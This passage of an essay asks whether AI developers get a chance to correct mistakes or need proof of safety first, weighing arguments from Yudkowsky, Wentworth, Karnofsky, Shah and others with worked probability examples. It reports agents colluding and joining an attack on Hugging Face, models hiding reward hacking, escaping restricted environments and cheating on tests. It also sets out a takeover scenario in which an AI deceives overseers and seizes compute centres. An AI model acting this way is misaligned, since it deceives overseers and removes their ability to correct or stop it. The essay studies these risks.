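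Agents have misbehaved together outside such experiments. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to work in isolation but found a way to communicate. It reports that 700 of them then joined an attack on the AI company Hugging Face.

Claude Opus 5.5 was an exception in Vaid's experiments. When it could see a cheat that had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. Vaid thinks differences in alignment training may partly explain this. If so, a correction carried over to a setting that single-agent tests don't cover. But the advantage may depend on the setting or the model version. Vaid cites another 2026 study, by Hu and colleagues, in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied hacks from its teammates' code far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did.

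## Whether there will be time to correct a mistake

After every failure described so far, people could still respond. Waymo took its cars off the freeways, OpenAI paused access to its long-running model, and METR investigated the agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face. An *irreversible failure* is one after which the designers can no longer correct the system or undo the harm. The case for demanding proof rests mostly on such failures, because designers who always get another attempt can rely on learning from their mistakes.

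### The first critical try

People usually solve hard problems by trying something, seeing it fail and trying again. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky writes that with unlimited attempts, researchers would work out within a hundred years which ideas for aligning AI are sound. But a mistake in aligning an AI capable of killing everyone could leave nobody alive to apply the lesson. He calls the first use of such a system the "first critical try".

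Yudkowsky accepts that researchers can learn a great deal from weaker systems first, but he worries that the lessons then have to hold in conditions where nobody has tested them. Developers can't train an AI by letting it try to kill people and penalising it afterwards. They have to train it where its mistakes are harmless and rely on its good behaviour carrying over to situations where mistakes would do harm.

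Yudkowsky gives several reasons to doubt that there will be time to correct a mistake. A more capable system has options that a weaker one lacked, so a problem may appear for the first time, or return after a patch had suppressed it. An AI may seriously consider overpowering its makers only once it expects to succeed. A rapid gain in ability could also break many safeguards at once. He cites human evolution as a precedent. It selected people for leaving descendants, and their behaviour served that end fairly well until technology, including contraception, advanced very quickly. This is a single case, and no engineers were monitoring natural selection for problems.

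Deception is especially important to the argument because a deceptive AI could hide every other problem. Yudkowsky guesses, while admitting he doesn't know, that deception will emerge about midway through the sequence of problems. If so, about half of the problems will appear only after AI systems have begun to deceive their overseers. He also expected deception to emerge at superintelligence, but far less capable models have already learned to conceal reward hacking. This supports his opponents' case, because a mild form of the problem appeared while people could still study it.

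Developers could deliberately provoke other problems early that would otherwise appear late. Yudkowsky thinks this would work only if they predicted all the dangerous ones, reproduced them, and found solutions that still worked when the problems arose naturally. Predicting them all would require the complete list that critics of patching consider impossible to make.

Yudkowsky argues that people need good grounds for confidence before they run the system, whether or not those grounds amount to a proof. He writes that he would accept a sufficiently useful AI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people, and that he doesn't care what method produced it.

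### How trial and error breaks down

John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, argues in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022) that humanity will probably survive if people can see problems with AI and fix them, so safety research should concentrate on situations in which they can't. Two such situations are widely discussed: abilities may jump so suddenly that the first system after the jump has to be right, or an AI may behave well only to deceive its overseers. Wentworth thinks some less dramatic failures to find and fix problems are at least as likely.

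Suppose a software executive pays developers to reduce error messages on a dashboard. The developers make the program fail silently, so the dashboard improves but customers have as much trouble as before. Wentworth expects the same result from training models on human approval, which rewards an AI for hiding problems as well as fixing them. Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning later had a similar effect.

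Sometimes nobody thinks to ask the right question. Wentworth imagines asking an AI to design a cheap fusion generator. The generator works perfectly and its owner publishes the plans, but somebody later notices that the design can easily be converted into a bomb. In other cases the evidence comes too slowly. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and no short laboratory test could show what decades of exposure would do to people's minds.

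Leaded petrol was a hidden problem, but governments could still ban it once they understood the harm. The fusion plans would be much harder to deal with, because nobody could recall them. A hidden problem becomes irreversible if people lose the means to act before they notice it. Wentworth considers the objection that humanity has survived even though large organisations constantly hide problems. He answers that wiping out the species was hard with twentieth-century abilities. His argument therefore also depends on how much damage an AI could do before anyone understood the problem.

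In *AI Safety Seems Hard to Measure*, Holden Karnofsky wishes that AI safety were more like car safety. He explains that crash tests predict real crashes fairly well, and that drivers can try a new car where there is little traffic. A fault that gets through usually leads to a handful of accidents and a recall. But an AI that behaves well while people control it may behave differently once it could take control itself, and nobody can safely test that situation.

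Volkswagen programmed some engines to limit their emissions only in the laboratory, and on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide. Karnofsky guesses that regulators caught the company by testing cars on real roads and by working out how the engines detected a test. Researchers have no equivalent of the road test for an AI with a chance to seize power, so they would have to rely on examining its inner workings, which they can do only in part.

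### Surviving fifty failures

An invented example shows how much depends on the chance that a failure is irreversible. Suppose people will meet n failures that nobody foresaw, and each is irreversible with probability p. If the failures are independent, the chance of surviving all of them is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The chance of surviving all 50 failures is about 61 per cent if p is 1 per cent, and about 0.5 per cent if p is 10 per cent. For a 95 per cent chance, p would have to be about 0.1 per cent. By the 3/n rule, people would have to survive about 3,000 failures to show that p was that low, so they could not get this assurance in time from experience alone.

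Nobody has measured either number. Barnett and Gillen argue in *Without fundamental advances, misalignment and catastrophe are the default outcomes* that an AI that did the equivalent of years of human research would have many opportunities to take irreversible, catastrophic actions, which is a reason to expect n to be large. But these opportunities aren't themselves failures, and a well-designed system might pass up nearly all of them.

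The formula also assumes that every failure is equally dangerous and that surviving one teaches people nothing about the next. Other assumptions give very different results:

| Assumption about the 50 potential failures | Survival if p = 1% | Survival if p = 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Independent and equally dangerous | 61% | 0.5% |
| The danger rises evenly from near zero to p | 77% | 7% |
| They have five causes, and people remove each cause after its first failure | 95% | 59% |
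| The danger rises evenly, and the first five failures reveal all five causes | 99.7% | 97% |
| Either all of them are irreversible or none is | 99% | 90% |

Gradual growth doesn't help much by itself, because the later failures still arrive when the danger is high. Removing causes helps far more, and the two together nearly eliminate the risk. But this depends on the causes appearing early. Suppose the first 25 failures are harmless and the other 25 have unrelated causes that appear only once the danger has reached 10 per cent per failure. The chance of survival is then 7 per cent, however well people dealt with the first 25.

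In the last row, a single fact, such as whether the AI would use a chance to take control, decides every case. The number of failures then no longer matters, and designers should work on establishing that fact.

Safeguards outside the AI can lower p directly. In AI Impacts' August 2019 interview, *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, Christiano spoke of several "saving throws", which are further chances for things to turn out well after something has gone wrong. If p is 10 per cent without them, and two independent safeguards each fail one time in ten, p falls to 0.1 per cent and the chance of surviving 50 failures rises to 95 per cent. This calculation holds only if the two safeguards don't share a weakness.

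### The 2019 dispute over proof

In the same month, contributors to the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment researchers, argued about whether powerful AI requires proof that it will be beneficial. In *AI Alignment Open Thread August 2019*, one contributor distinguished two claims. The normative claim is that building powerful AI without something close to such a proof would be irresponsible. The empirical claim is that running it without one makes catastrophe nearly inevitable. The contributor rejected the empirical claim but was unsure about the normative one because powerful AI might reduce other threats to humanity.

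The best argument the contributor could also think of for the empirical claim was that powerful AI will change the world so much that the result will be either very good or very bad. On this view, very bad results are much more likely because human values are easy to get wrong, and only a proof could rule them all out. The contributor thought this would probably be right if designers had to write down a goal and give it to a perfect maximiser. But designers have many other options, including systems that defer to people.

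It is hard to find anyone who has defended the empirical claim in full. *List of disagreements in AI safety*, a wiki page that maps such disputes, raises the question of whether anyone argues for proof-level guarantees. The closest statement another participant in the 2019 discussion could find came from Yudkowsky in 2012. It concerned only whether an AI stays stable when it modifies itself, a much narrower question than whether its effects will be good. Tegmark and Omohundro came closer in 2023, when they called proof the only path to controllable AGI.

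The contributor rejected the claim mainly because people gain confidence in many ways besides proof and repeated failure. A traveller can be confident of catching a flight without first proving that the plan will work or missing several flights. The contributor conceded that in computer security, perhaps nothing short of proof gives confidence against an adversary. But designers might use other evidence to establish that the AI won't become an adversary. Yudkowsky would also like to rely on this, but he is far more pessimistic about achieving it.

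Another participant did expect disaster without proofs, but mainly because the lack of a proof would be a sign that the designers didn't understand their system. Designing a sorting algorithm takes almost the same insights as proving that it sorts. Engineers likewise start from an understanding of their design and use tests to catch what they overlooked. They can make a beam twice as strong as it needs to be, but nobody knows which quantity to double to make an AI safer. The original contributor replied that "deception" may have no exact definition, in which case testers could still recognise clear cases of it but a proof would be very difficult.

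The thread also mentions the fear that the first nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. No trial could have tested this safely, so physicists relied on calculation. They had no proof of the outcome, but they had a theory of nuclear reactions that experiments had tested. The example supports both participants. People can be justified in taking a step that would be fatal if they were wrong, even without proof that it is safe. But the physicists' confidence came from a tested theory, and AI research does not have an equivalent yet.

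### Whether smaller failures come first

Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, argued in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* that if AI improves gradually, systems will fail in survivable ways before they can fail in fatal ones, and researchers will correct the causes. As an example, he said that a large research effort followed after people noticed that AI systems were treating some groups unfairly. Mainly for this reason, he estimated about a 90 per cent chance that advanced AI would not cause human extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from people concerned with the long-term future. He called the figure extremely rough, and it did not take other researchers' opinions into account.

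Shah thought that an AI could hardly cause extinction without deceiving people, since they would otherwise switch it off. He would be very surprised if nobody had caught an earlier system hiding information. But participants in the 2019 discussion said that the warning might come late, because an objective may work well until the system is clever enough to exploit its flaws. They said people might also misread the warning, because an AI that is excellent at covert planning could be poor at conversation, and its overseers might not take its odd behaviour seriously.

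Warning signs have since appeared, much as Shah expected. Models have hidden their hacking and escaped from restricted environments, and agents have attacked a company. These incidents are good evidence that the first visible sign of trouble will not be the final disaster. They are weaker evidence that every fatal problem will have a mild early version, because a problem without one would not have shown up yet.

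Shah expected others to disagree with him on whether developers will repair causes or only "hack around" the symptoms and release the system again. The record is mixed. OpenAI addressed a cause when it trained its long-running model to remember instructions, but Claude Fable 5.2 seems to cheat less partly because it recognises obvious temptations. In the table's terms, the second kind of correction removes a warning but leaves the cause in place.

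Even gradual progress could produce a sudden danger, because a modest improvement in skill can turn a plan that is almost certain to fail into one that will probably succeed. A participant in the thread describes an AI that breaks into a computing centre, uses the hardware to become more capable, and repeats this with better-protected centres until nobody can stop it. The AI would be making a mistake to try if it were likely to fail at any stage. If it has to succeed 20 times in a row and has a 50 per cent chance each time, it gets through about once in a million attempts. With a 90 per cent chance each time it gets through 12 per cent of the time, and with a 99 per cent chance, 82 per cent of the time.

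Others replied that weaker AIs would already have attacked the easiest targets, and that somebody might notice the first break-in and shut the centre down. Reckless systems would also act too early and give themselves away. The threshold removes the warning only if the AI waits until it can win and conceals its intentions until then, so in this case sudden danger depends on deception.

If an AI reliably accepts correction, developers can recover from most of its other faults. *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), a reply to Wentworth, considers whether developers could build such an AI by iteration. They would start with a fairly powerful AI that is more or less under control and accepts correction in situations like those in its training, then carefully improve it until it accepts correction in every situation. The essay leaves open whether this would work with a fairly powerful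 AI, but says that trying to build a superintelligence that accepts correction would be reckless and likely to fail.

### The cost of waiting for proof

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky argues that developers can't wait for the best possible evidence, though even a small chance of an irreversible failure would justify waiting if it had no downside. He estimates that two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others will be able to. He adds that an agreement among the largest developers would only delay this unless progress in hardware and software stopped everywhere.

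This leads to an argument for going ahead without proof, which *Alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* criticises. Alignment bootstrapping means using each generation of AI to help make the next one safe. Its supporters can admit that the plan might kill everyone and still defend it by saying that another company would otherwise build superintelligence with worse methods. The essay compares them to rocket builders who point out that they have progressed from maple to oak, even though they have no material that survives burning fuel.

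Whether waiting reduces the risk depends on what the first system does about its rivals. Suppose a careful developer's AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if released now and none if the developer waits for a proof. During the wait there is a 50 per cent chance that a rival releases an AI with a 30 per cent chance of causing one. Waiting then carries a risk of 15 per cent, so releasing now looks safer. But this assumes that an early release stops the rival. If the rival is just as likely to go ahead anyway, the total risk of releasing now is

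1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5 per cent

and waiting is better after all. These numbers are invented, but the assumption matters whatever the numbers are. Yudkowsky argues that a weak, safe system would not stop anyone, and that a system strong enough to do so would itself be dangerous. A developer who cites less careful competitors as a reason to hurry therefore needs a plan for how its own system will make their systems less dangerous.

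Competition can also give a developer a reason to stop. The Alignment Forum discussion gives a hypothetical example in which two teams have cut so many corners that one has a 99 per cent chance of causing disaster and the other 98 per cent. If the riskier team publicly withdraws, its rival no longer has to hurry and might reduce its own risk to 1 per cent. Withdrawing would then give a 99 per cent chance that the rival succeeds safely, while racing gives the riskier team at best a 1 per cent chance of succeeding safely itself. If disaster is assigned a value of zero, racing makes sense only if the team values its own success more than 99 times as highly as its rival's.

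The result depends on the rival slowing down and on there being no third team. As another participant pointed out, each side would prefer the other to withdraw first, so both may keep going. The calculation is most useful against the claim that a race always forces everyone to continue. It is less reassuring if Yudkowsky is right that there will soon be five more competitors.

Delay has drawbacks even without a race. Waymo's record suggests that hundreds more injuries would have happened if it had waited for a proof, and a powerful AI might prevent much greater harm. How long developers would have to wait depends on what they want to prove. AI can now prove some properties of software within days, so waiting for a proof about the software that contains an AI might cause little delay. Nobody knows when, or whether, anyone could prove that a general AI's effects will be acceptable. A developer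 who refuses to release an AI without that proof may be letting somebody else release one first.
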